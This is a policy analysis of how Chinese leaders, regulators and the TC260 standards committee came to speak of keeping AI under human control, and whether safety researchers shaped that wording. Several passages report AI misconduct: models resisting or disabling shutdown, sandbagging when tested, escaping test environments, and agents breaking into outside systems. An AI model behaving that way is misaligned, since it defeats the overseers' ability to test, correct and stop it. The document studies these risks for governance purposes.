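The Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, sometimes holds study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi gives a speech. It held sessions on AI in 2018 and in April 2025. These sessions are among the best chances a scientist has to address the whole leadership at once.

Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, directs a large AI laboratory, is a dean at Peking University and serves on several of the government's high-level science advisory bodies. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, probably the same one that Huang Tiejun of BAAI worked on. Gao and his co-authors considered an AI system that could improve its own design. Each improved version might be better at making further improvements, until the system far exceeded human abilities. This is the "intelligence explosion" that *Qiushi* would warn about five years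 later. Sheehan quotes the paper's conclusion that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Researchers abroad had made similar arguments for years, and Sheehan thought the paper notable mainly because Gao was so influential in Chinese science and politics.

The text of Gao's lecture to the Politburo is not public, so it is unclear whether he made this argument there. He gave the lecture three years before the paper came out, and he has not always sounded so alarmed. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024 where Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

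Zheng Nanning, who lectured on 25 April 2025, has even less connection with the subject. He specialises in computer vision and computer architecture and has rarely discussed large models in public, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. He was president of Xi'an Jiaotong University from 2003 to 2014 and a delegate to three Party congresses. Yao would have been a more obvious choice for a briefing on loss of control. Zheng's record suggests that scientific eminence and long service in Party-led institutions mattered more than views on catastrophic risk.

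Xi's speech at the session nevertheless went further on safety than the leadership's earlier statements. He said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before. He asked officials to speed up work on laws and ethical guidelines and to build "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Much of the speech, though, dealt with development. He wanted breakthroughs in basic research and self-reliance in advanced chips, and he promised AI companies help with taxes, finance and government purchasing.

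Concordia AI considered this one of the most specific accounts of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document until then. It also found the readout, the official summary of the session, rather generic, with no mention of generative AI or artificial general intelligence. A ministry could therefore carry out Xi's instruction by preparing for leaks, fraud or cyberattacks, without testing whether a model might escape human control.

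The Beijing researchers may deserve some credit for the idea of emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that, seven months before the session, Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang signed an international statement asking governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Singer and colleagues also thought that a recent speech by Xi, apparently this one, might reflect the group's influence.

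But Xi's speechwriters could have taken these words from China's standard language on emergencies rather than from the scientists' statement. China's emergency response law already divides the handling of disasters into four phases, and Xi's phrase closely follows the names of two of them, "monitoring and early warning" and "response and rescue". In July 2024, two months before the scientists' statement, the Party used similar words about biological threats in a passage that also called for oversight of AI safety. In February 2025, two months before Xi spoke, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

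The researchers may have had their effect earlier, by helping to persuade officials to count AI among such hazards. Influencing the agenda in this way would matter more than supplying a phrase, but the public documents do not show who persuaded the officials.

### What company founders get

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, reached the top leaders much faster than any committee member could expect to. In January 2025 his company released R1, a model that showed Chinese AI could compete with the best in the world. Within weeks he had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi, according to Singer and colleagues. Their discussions are not public, and the leaders may have wanted mainly to show support for a successful company. Still, R1 could help with growth and self-reliance, which were already among their main aims. Concordia AI suggests that DeepSeek's success may also have prompted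 the Politburo session. Four days after the session, Xi visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai.

Companies are also well represented on the committees that do technical work. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up a 41-member committee to write AI standards, including ones for testing models and managing risk. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) names members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. These members can argue over the details of tests that their own companies may later have to run. As far as outsiders can tell, Xue's committee has had no such practical task for years.

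Even in work aimed at foreigners, where the safety researchers are strongest, business people hold prominent posts. China announced a new AI experts committee at the World Internet Conference in November 2024, partly to promote its views on AI governance. It named the founder of Alibaba Cloud chief expert, Jiang and Cao reported in *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert*. Zeng has co-chaired the conference's AI committee, apparently the same body, since that year. Foreign executives also have access to leaders. In October 2026 Ding discussed AI development and governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, chaired by Tim Cook of Apple, according to Xinhua.

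A founder with access to Xi will not necessarily argue against safety. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, though Zhang and colleagues note that it has not published the results. If those tests revealed something alarming, Liang would know before Zeng or Yao, and he has already met the people who could act on it.

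## Wording in Party documents and Xi Jinping's speeches

Xue and Zeng advise officials mostly in private, but some of their advice may appear in Party publications. The strongest candidate is the idea that AI must always remain under human control. A committee that Xue chaired put it into an official document in 2021, and Xi Jinping took it up two years later. However, the wording is plain and harder to trace to a single source than "deep synthesis", which pointed to Tencent.

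| Date | Text | Who issued it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI; Zeng Yi led the drafting | "controllability of AI systems" |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethical Norms | The science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping announced it | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
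| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | The Party leadership | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| 17 July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi Jinping | "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |
| 19 November 2026 | Record of Xi's meeting with Trump | Xinhua, the state news agency | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

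### From "controllable" to "human control"

Zeng led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which Tsinghua, Peking University and several research institutes endorsed on the day BAAI released them. The *Principles* asked developers to keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems, but did not mention human control. A final clause encouraged research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng was early in raising these risks, since Sheehan dates the first signs of such concern among China's leading scientists to about 2020.

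He may have taken the vocabulary of control from the leadership. Xi had called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable the year before, and the Principles' clause on risk includes all three ideas. But he may not have been thinking of Xi, since engineers use the same words about aircraft and power stations. Either way, China's leaders could not have got the word "controllable" from the Principles, because Xi had already used it.

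Zeng also had foreign readers in mind. He said the Principles showed "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

The phrase about human control appeared two years later in the Ethical Norms, under the heading "Assurance of Controllability and Trustworthiness" in CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Xue's committee was therefore elaborating on a word that Xi had already approved. It gave control to humans but did not specify which humans, so a Party official could read the sentence as giving control to the state.

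Just before that sentence, the committee lists people's rights to accept or refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time, and to shut the system down at any time. Someone worried about losing control of an AI system would want the right to shut it down, but the other two rights sound more like consumer protection. The notice introducing the norms refers to public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, but does not mention catastrophe. The committee also told readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks".

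Sheehan nevertheless considers the sentence the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI were entering Chinese policy debate. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that before ChatGPT the science ministry was the only part of the government that had raised the loss of human control. It is not publicly known who wrote the sentence, but Zeng, who sat on the committee, would at least have known this meaning of the phrase from advising the Cambridge project.

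The researchers got their phrase into an official document two years before Xi used it, when hardly anyone else in government was discussing the subject. This timing supports the view that they influenced policy. But the document was a set of norms that carried no penalties, and it was issued by a single ministry's committee.

### Xi takes up the phrase

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Under the ministry's English text, developers are responsible for keeping AI under human control and should also make their systems easier to explain and predict. The United Nations published an official document with the same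 wording.

Sheehan thought a sentence in the Initiative echoed one in the science ministry's norms. The two are so close that the Initiative's drafters may well have worked from the norms, since officials often prefer wording that another ministry has already cleared. If the drafters did so, Xue's committee supplied a phrase to China's top leader, perhaps without anyone consulting Xue.

Diplomats are another possible source. In July 2023, three months before the Initiative, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people should be able to press a "stop button at critical moments". The foreign ministry was therefore already using similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of extinction from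 AI, quotes both remarks. Zeng, one of the researchers, also briefed the Council and warned that AI might replace humanity. Both men had presumably prepared their remarks beforehand, so neither need have borrowed from the other.

The timing of the Initiative was probably influenced more by Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened two weeks later. Governments prepare for such meetings well in advance, and Chinese officials afraid of being left out had good reason to publish their own principles first. The summit would explain why Xi spoke in October, but not why he chose words that his science ministry's committee had used in 2021.

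The paper that Yao and Xue helped write with Hinton, Bengio and other experts could have influenced the Initiative only if officials had seen a draft, because it came out on 24 October, six days after Xi's announcement. *AI for good*, an Asia News Network commentary on the Initiative, says the paper's ideas "are echoed in the Initiative". The first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety came later still. Of the scientists' well-known warnings that year, those early enough to have influenced the Initiative include the extinction statement Zeng signed and a forum on AI safety that BAAI held in June.

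Once Xi had used the phrase "human control", Chinese officials had a reason to repeat it that was unrelated to the researchers. At a meeting of TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, in early November 2023, a CAC bureau director proposed treating the Initiative as a guiding framework for standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. An official who used the phrase after that might have been copying Xi without having heard of the Ethical Norms. Later uses are therefore much weaker evidence of the researchers' influence than the phrase's first appearance in a speech by Xi.

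The older vocabulary also remained in use. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued at a conference there in July, called for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in AI.

### The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety

Two weeks after the Shanghai conference, the Party leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Its decision included a clause on AI, which the Party translated into English as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

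The word for safety is again *anquan*, so its meaning depends heavily on context. The clause is in a long section on national security, in a part about protecting the public. That part covers disaster prevention and relief, food and medicine safety, and early warning of biological threats. It then calls for stronger cybersecurity and, immediately after that, for the AI oversight system. A different section briefly mentions content produced by generative AI.

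Sheehan concluded from this that the leaders were thinking of harm on the scale of a natural disaster, an industrial accident or an epidemic, rather than chatbots that produce forbidden political content. He told Colville that he had not seen AI safety used in this public-safety sense in such a senior document before.

He is probably right about the scale, but the position of the clause doesn't settle what kind of disaster the leaders feared. The clause comes straight after cybersecurity, where an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid would fit at least as well as an AI system escaping its developers' control. It does not mention advanced models, weapons or human control, or specify which agency should do the overseeing and what that agency could order a company to do.

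The official commentaries that followed differ on the answer. An explainer published with the decision named risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". The first two are common worries about AI, and the explainer did not explicitly mention the dangers that concern Yao or Zeng. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, came much closer to those dangers, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and work on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation.

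An official in the eastern coastal province of Jiangsu wrote that article. The newspaper's editors evidently found his interpretation acceptable, but a provincial official is a less reliable guide to what the leadership meant than an explainer issued with the decision. The two texts are compatible if the Party meant the clause to cover many risks. Officials who wanted to work on either catastrophic risks or privacy could then cite it.

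The researchers were active in the months before the plenum. At a meeting of the International Dialogues in Beijing in March 2024, Yao and others agreed on red lines that AI developers should not cross, and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed. Yao was also a senior adviser to an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by Bengio and published in May. At the Shanghai conference in July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers published a report asking governments to fund AI safety research and share the results. That report came too late to affect the plenum decision much, since the decision must have been nearly finished by then.

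Sheehan told Colville that Yao is one of the computer scientists the government listens to most. But he said outsiders can only infer from circumstantial evidence whether Yao's message reaches the top leaders.

Other events before the plenum could have had the same result. China had signed the Bletchley Park declaration on risks from the most advanced AI the previous November. Sheehan told Colville that after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo and the Central Committee stopped treating AI mainly as a public opinion problem they could leave to the CAC and began treating it as a question of national power. The leadership already keeps a list of threats to public safety, and might well have added AI to it for that reason alone.

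At this step, the order of events therefore neither supports nor undercuts the case that the researchers influenced the wording. Both they and foreign governments spoke before the clause appeared, and it contains no phrase distinctive to either group.

The clause is still better evidence against the signalling interpretation than any of Xi's statements about human control. Its main readers were Chinese officials, who would have to carry it out, and the leadership had little to gain abroad from one line deep in a document about domestic policy. The leadership also used the clause to ask the government to build something, so it comes closer than vocabulary alone to showing what officials work on.

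### "Loss of control" in the Shanghai speech

*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) combines the different vocabularies. Xi gave the speech on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He said that AI must be "secure and controllable", which is close to his 2018 wording, and a few sentences later that it must be "always under human control". Near the end he said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

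Rebecca Arcesati, who heads technology research at MERICS, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that the last phrase was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but while discussing future technologies in general.

Arcesati thought Xi probably meant AI systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Inherent risks would come from the model itself, so he may have been thinking of design flaws as well as misuse. But Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had used "human control" in a broad sense that included preserving people's judgement and power.

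Xi's staff could have found the phrase without reading anything by Zeng or Yao. The CAC's standards committee described a loss-of-control scenario in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, and a year later it made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. If the researchers influenced Xi's wording, they may have done so through that committee. The passage on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response had an even closer source in Xi's own remarks at the Politburo session of April 2025, where he asked for nearly the same things.

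Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gave a different explanation in the same forum. Lu wrote that when Chinese models were far behind American ones, officials thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem and were content to regulate how companies used them. Now that China is close to catching up, it has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Singer and Sheehan similarly argue that Chinese policy changes with the leadership's confidence in the country's technology.

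The occasion supports Lu's account. Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over the next five years. Right after calling for human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China often makes about American export controls. But Lu also pointed out that Xi had given safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. That conference and the January session suggest that his interest in safety was not only for foreign audiences.

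Two recent accidents involving AI did not start Xi talking about loss of control, because his warning in January came before both. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the speech, which left little time for the incident to affect what Xi said. In August, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. The two incidents may have kept officials interested in the problem.

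They could also have made officials more interested in control without bringing them closer to the researchers' views. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He wanted stronger AI *anquan*, but the danger he described was American models threatening Chinese networks. A minister with that concern would be more likely to fund cyber defences than research into whether Chinese models obey their developers.

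The chronology supports the case for the researchers' influence somewhat better here than at the Third Plenum. Gao Wen and his co-authors had written about an uncontrollable "intelligence explosion" five years before the speech, and Zeng had spent years on the subject. By 2026, however, the CAC's committee and many scientists and governments abroad had also raised it before Xi did, and any of them could have been his source.

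### What China recorded of the Xi–Trump meeting

Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments had already agreed to set up a China–US AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Xi told Trump on that visit that "AI must be kept under human control". Xi also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

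China's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains only one sentence from Xi about AI. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That phrase has the same English wording in the 2023 Initiative. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account mentions neither an agreement on AI nor the dialogue planned for that month.

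Xinhua's Chinese-language report, but not its English one, lists "super intelligence" among the fields in which Trump wanted the two countries to cooperate more closely, along with farm products and energy. Trump apparently saw it as an opportunity, whereas Zeng treats superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction.

American officials described a more substantial conversation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. The Chinese account mentions neither agreement. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi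 calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

If Bessent's description is accurate, human control in Shenzhen may have referred fairly narrowly to keeping a person in charge of weapons. Armies and diplomats have long been concerned with this. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and China had earlier sent the United Nations a position paper on military AI. A general can support these positions because he distrusts software or fears an accidental war, without believing that AI might develop its own aims.

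The Shenzhen sentence adds almost no evidence that the researchers shape policy, even though its wording is nearly identical to their 2021 norms. Xi had been using the phrase for three years, and whoever prepared his notes for the meeting could have copied it from one of his earlier speeches.

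## Risk frameworks from the cyberspace regulator's standards committee

Xi's speeches contain very little advice for developers on keeping AI systems under human control. The most detailed official advice comes from TC260, the CAC's cybersecurity standards committee. Every September since 2024 it has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risks of AI and suggests ways to reduce them.

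The framework is not legally binding, but TC260 can later turn the framework's suggestions into technical standards. The committee described AI escaping human control well before Xi is known to have mentioned that danger. If the Beijing researchers helped put that scenario into the framework, they influenced the work of China's main AI regulator.

### How the framework works

The committee sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, as when a model invents facts or an attacker has tampered with its training data. Application risks come from the way people use AI, for example in cyberattacks. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, which in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The committee sets out technical countermeasures for each group, followed by measures for government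 and guidelines for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) presents the pairing of risks with countermeasures as the core of the framework. Version 2.0, for instance, includes the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. One of its countermeasures is to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. This would help limit what a model memorises, but it would do less to address another risk the framework mentions, that a model can look up outside documents while answering a question.

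For loss of control, they suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A year later, the committee's own version 3.0 gave a reason to doubt that a stop button would be enough. It described models that changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user had told them to shut down.

The framework uses *anquan* in nearly all its senses. Version 2.0 covers almost thirty risks, including forbidden content and lost jobs. In version 3.0, the inherent risks include models that deceive their testers, but also "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States. An official could act on much of this list without addressing catastrophic risk.

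### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Subject | Version 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Version 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Version 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Preventing loss of control becomes one of the framework's principles | Some existing models have reportedly resisted shutdown or hidden their abilities |
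| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | No substantial discussion | Flaws can spread to other products, and criminals can train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Self-accelerating AI | Not part of the scenario | Intelligence might make a sudden, unexpected leap | AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend |

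The biggest change is in the treatment of loss of control. In 2024 the drafters wrote that nobody could rule it out in future. In 2026 they added a box on reports that some models had detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and that others had broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

That last case closely matches what OpenAI admitted two months earlier about the break-in at Hugging Face. The committee credited its examples to industry reports, so it may have included them without prompting from Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao.

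In the preface to version 3.0, the drafters wrote that AI had begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. They asked readers to be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction would go beyond what humans could foresee and control. Gao Wen and his co-authors had made a much more alarming version of this argument in 2021.

The preface also makes the apparent link between Zeng and the *Qiushi* article of November 2026 on an "intelligence explosion" less certain. *Qiushi*'s writers could have taken the idea from the regulator's document instead of from his July speech. The journal's website, 求是网, had published the official notice of version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the day after the framework's release.

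The committee's treatment of weapons also changed. Version 1.0 already mentioned that malicious people might obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it such knowledge. In version 3.0 the drafters also discussed cyberweapons, warning that an attacker could use ordinary language to instruct AI to carry out a complex cyberattack, or could even build and spread autonomous attack tools.

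Open-weight models are a more awkward subject for a Chinese regulator, because so many of the leading ones are Chinese. Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, but they found its proposed remedy unsatisfying, which was only to better assess how flaws spread from one model to others.

In version 3.0, the committee described the weaknesses of both open models and closed ones, whose safeguards outsiders cannot easily inspect. Its position is close to Fu Ying's argument for openness, but it also acknowledged much of what worries Bengio. A state television interviewer said that the new version had drawn red lines for downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The document contains no penalties, so those limits depend on companies choosing to follow them.

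The committee also changed its general principles in a way the researchers would probably welcome. In version 3.0 it promised to study agreed rules for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. But it promised only to study them, and the same sentence describes innovation and development as the "first priority".

Another principle combines laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends with a call for AI to always remain under human control. Xi had already used nearly all of these words, so he is a likelier source than any scientist for that passage, at least.

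### Who drafted and explained it

The most direct way to test the researchers' influence on the framework is to check whether their institutions are among its contributors. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies. They named only Alibaba and Huawei, so it is unclear from their description whether the other contributors included BAAI, Beijing-AISI, Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

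The official announcements identify the organisers more clearly. The CAC's notice on version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, credits the national computer emergency response centre, a CAC body, with bringing the contributors together. For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. It refers to everyone else only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies.

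The CAC's own network therefore ran the drafting both times. Scientists from BAAI or Tsinghua may still have written important passages, since the CAC often asks outsiders to draft parts of its regulations. But even an institution's name in the acknowledgements would not show which clauses its staff worked on, or whether they did more than comment on a draft. Minutes or marked-up drafts would be much better evidence.

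The experts who explained the framework to the public are another sign of whom the regulator relies on. The best-known commentary on version 2.0 is by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. He considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates, and thought it had brought existential risks, such as AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy consideration.

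Hong's reading is more useful because he is not one of the Beijing safety researchers and had no long-standing campaign to vindicate. Sheehan and Singer warn that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to how officials will act. "Policy consideration" is also a modest claim, since it would hold if the committee had only added a danger to its list, whether or not anyone had money or staff to deal with it.

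The Straits Times describes an expert commentary on the CAC's website that went equally far and may or may not be Hong's. Its author said the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". The regulator was evidently willing to publish that interpretation under its own name, where Chinese companies look for guidance.

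The commentary on version 3.0 was more practical. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carried a state television report with three experts. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre wanted professionals to test regularly for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to test the strength of models' safeguards. He said China urgently needed to fill these gaps. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained how China could combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and official inspections. Tang Ning, from a cybersecurity industry alliance, talked about sharing case studies and writing standards.

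In the report, none of the three spoke about AI threatening human survival, although the document they were explaining goes further on the subject than its predecessors. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed on state television, focused on AI agents that can do damage in the physical world. Broadcasters may have chosen people who could give companies practical advice, so the absence of Zeng or Yao is weak evidence of who was involved in the drafting. It does suggest that officials did not need a famous scientist to give the framework authority.

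The wording of version 1.0 is a better sign of the researchers' influence. In 2024 the drafters imagined an AI that copied itself and sought power. Six months earlier, at the International Dialogues in Beijing, Yao and others had agreed on red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, and AI that seeks undue power. These are unusual ideas for a cybersecurity committee to come up with by itself. But foreign researchers had discussed both for years, and an engineer at the CAC could have read about them in English. The resemblance makes some influence from the AI safety field very likely, but it doesn't show whether that influence came through the Beijing researchers.

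Geopolitechs reported in 2025 that scholars were still debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have little effect on policy, because the government had become much more cautious. It also suggested that annual updates let the CAC stay influential without issuing new binding rules. That gives the regulator a reason of its own to cover every danger under discussion, since leaving one out might lead another ministry to take it up.

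### From framework to standard

Labelling of AI-generated content shows how quickly a risk in the framework can become a duty for companies. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. By October 2025, it had completed some of the labelling standards, and they were in force. A year after that, labelling requirements were driving stricter enforcement of China's AI rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

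The framework probably deserves only part of the credit for labelling. The CAC first required labels on fabricated audio and video in 2019, five years before version 1.0 of the framework, and it already had strong reasons to want them for text and images. The committee therefore helped carry out something the regulator had long wanted.

Risk grading is a better test because it was new in version 2.0. That version proposed grading an AI system by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after publishing the idea, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on it, which suggests that it had planned the standard before releasing the framework. Version 3.0 has an appendix on the principles of grading.

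A grading standard could eventually matter for catastrophic risk, because if intelligence counts towards the grade, regulators could put the most capable models in the top category and require more of their developers. However, the drafters wanted sector regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. That approach suits a hospital diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose model that might escape control, since such a model does not belong to any one sector.

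No formal standard devoted to loss of control is known to have followed in the same way. One obstacle may be that specialists have not agreed on what the term means. In its 2025 *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding chair was Fu Ying, reported that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. It noted that in ordinary Chinese the word can describe a machine that stops working as intended or people who have lost the ability to manage it. Checking whether people could regain control of a model that was trying to evade them is also much harder than checking whether a video carries a label, and even American laboratories have trouble doing it.

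AI agents offer a more likely route into formal standards. The CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in their May 2026 opinions on agents, and version 3.0 has a long appendix on managing agents' risks. The drafters described agents that misunderstand an instruction or use tools without permission, which are failures engineers can write tests for. Some of the resulting safeguards, such as tight limits on what an agent may access, would also help against a system that deliberately resisted its users.

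This could give the Beijing researchers some of what they want without requiring anyone to accept their views on extinction. It would also make their influence harder to see, because a bank worried about an agent sending money to the wrong account would favor the same rules.

### Foreign and Chinese readers

If the framework is mainly diplomacy, its passages on catastrophe are evidence for the signalling reading. Foreigners are probably part of the intended audience. All three versions have an official English text. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives its purpose as implementing Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and building consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. Version 3.0 also promotes the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

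In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke described the English release of version 3.0 as "clearly aimed for Western audiences". That is surely right about the translation, but a ministry can write a document for its own companies and then translate it for foreigners with little effort.

The way the committee released the framework suggests that it was aimed more at Chinese readers than foreign ones. The committee published all three versions during the annual national cybersecurity week, and launched the latest at the opening ceremony in Jinan, a provincial capital. Sheehan and Singer noted that China could have presented version 2.0 at the United Nations General Assembly the following week; China instead used that occasion for a vaguer initiative on international cooperation. They concluded that the framework was written primarily for Chinese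 standards bodies, ministries and developers.

The framework's use inside China is stronger evidence than the choice of venue. Foreign diplomats do not need a plan for Chinese technical standards or an invitation to help draft one. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen said that although version 3.0 was not mandatory, regulators might use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. This gives Chinese developers a reason to read it before any of it becomes binding.

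The expert commentaries on version 2.0 count against the idea that officials added loss of control to the framework for diplomatic effect. Hong wrote in Chinese, and so did the expert who warned about human survival on the CAC's website, where the regulator had little to gain from impressing a foreign government. Still, a framework written mainly for Chinese companies could contain a few passages meant mainly for foreigners, and the pace of follow-up is roughly what one would expect if those on loss of control were among them. Labelling became a standard within about a year, while loss of control has moved much more slowly.

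## Binding rules, economic plans and what companies must do

A voluntary framework from TC260 describes AI escaping human control. The standard that matters most to anyone launching a chatbot in China, also prepared by TC260, deals mainly with what the chatbot says.

### What a company must do before launching a chatbot

Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before it offers the public a chatbot that could shape opinion or mobilise people. As SESEC explains, TC260 published a technical document in early 2024 to set a clear standard for that assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is based on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025.

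The company samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the rest. Once the model is trained, the company samples its answers, and at least 90 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks. The chatbot must refuse obviously extreme questions but answer all others, so a company cannot pass by building one that refuses everything. The company must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker can use to control a model.

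The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language the service supports, and update it at least once a month. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of 31 risks. These violations include undermining national unity and endangering national security. The other risks include discrimination, unfair business practices and unreliable answers.

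Sample questions, partly written by a body that was important in drafting the standard, give an idea of what the political tests involve. In them, discussion of Taiwan's democratisation counts as a threat to national unity. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek chatbots named none and instead described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's chatbot named some, along with government-sponsored programmes.

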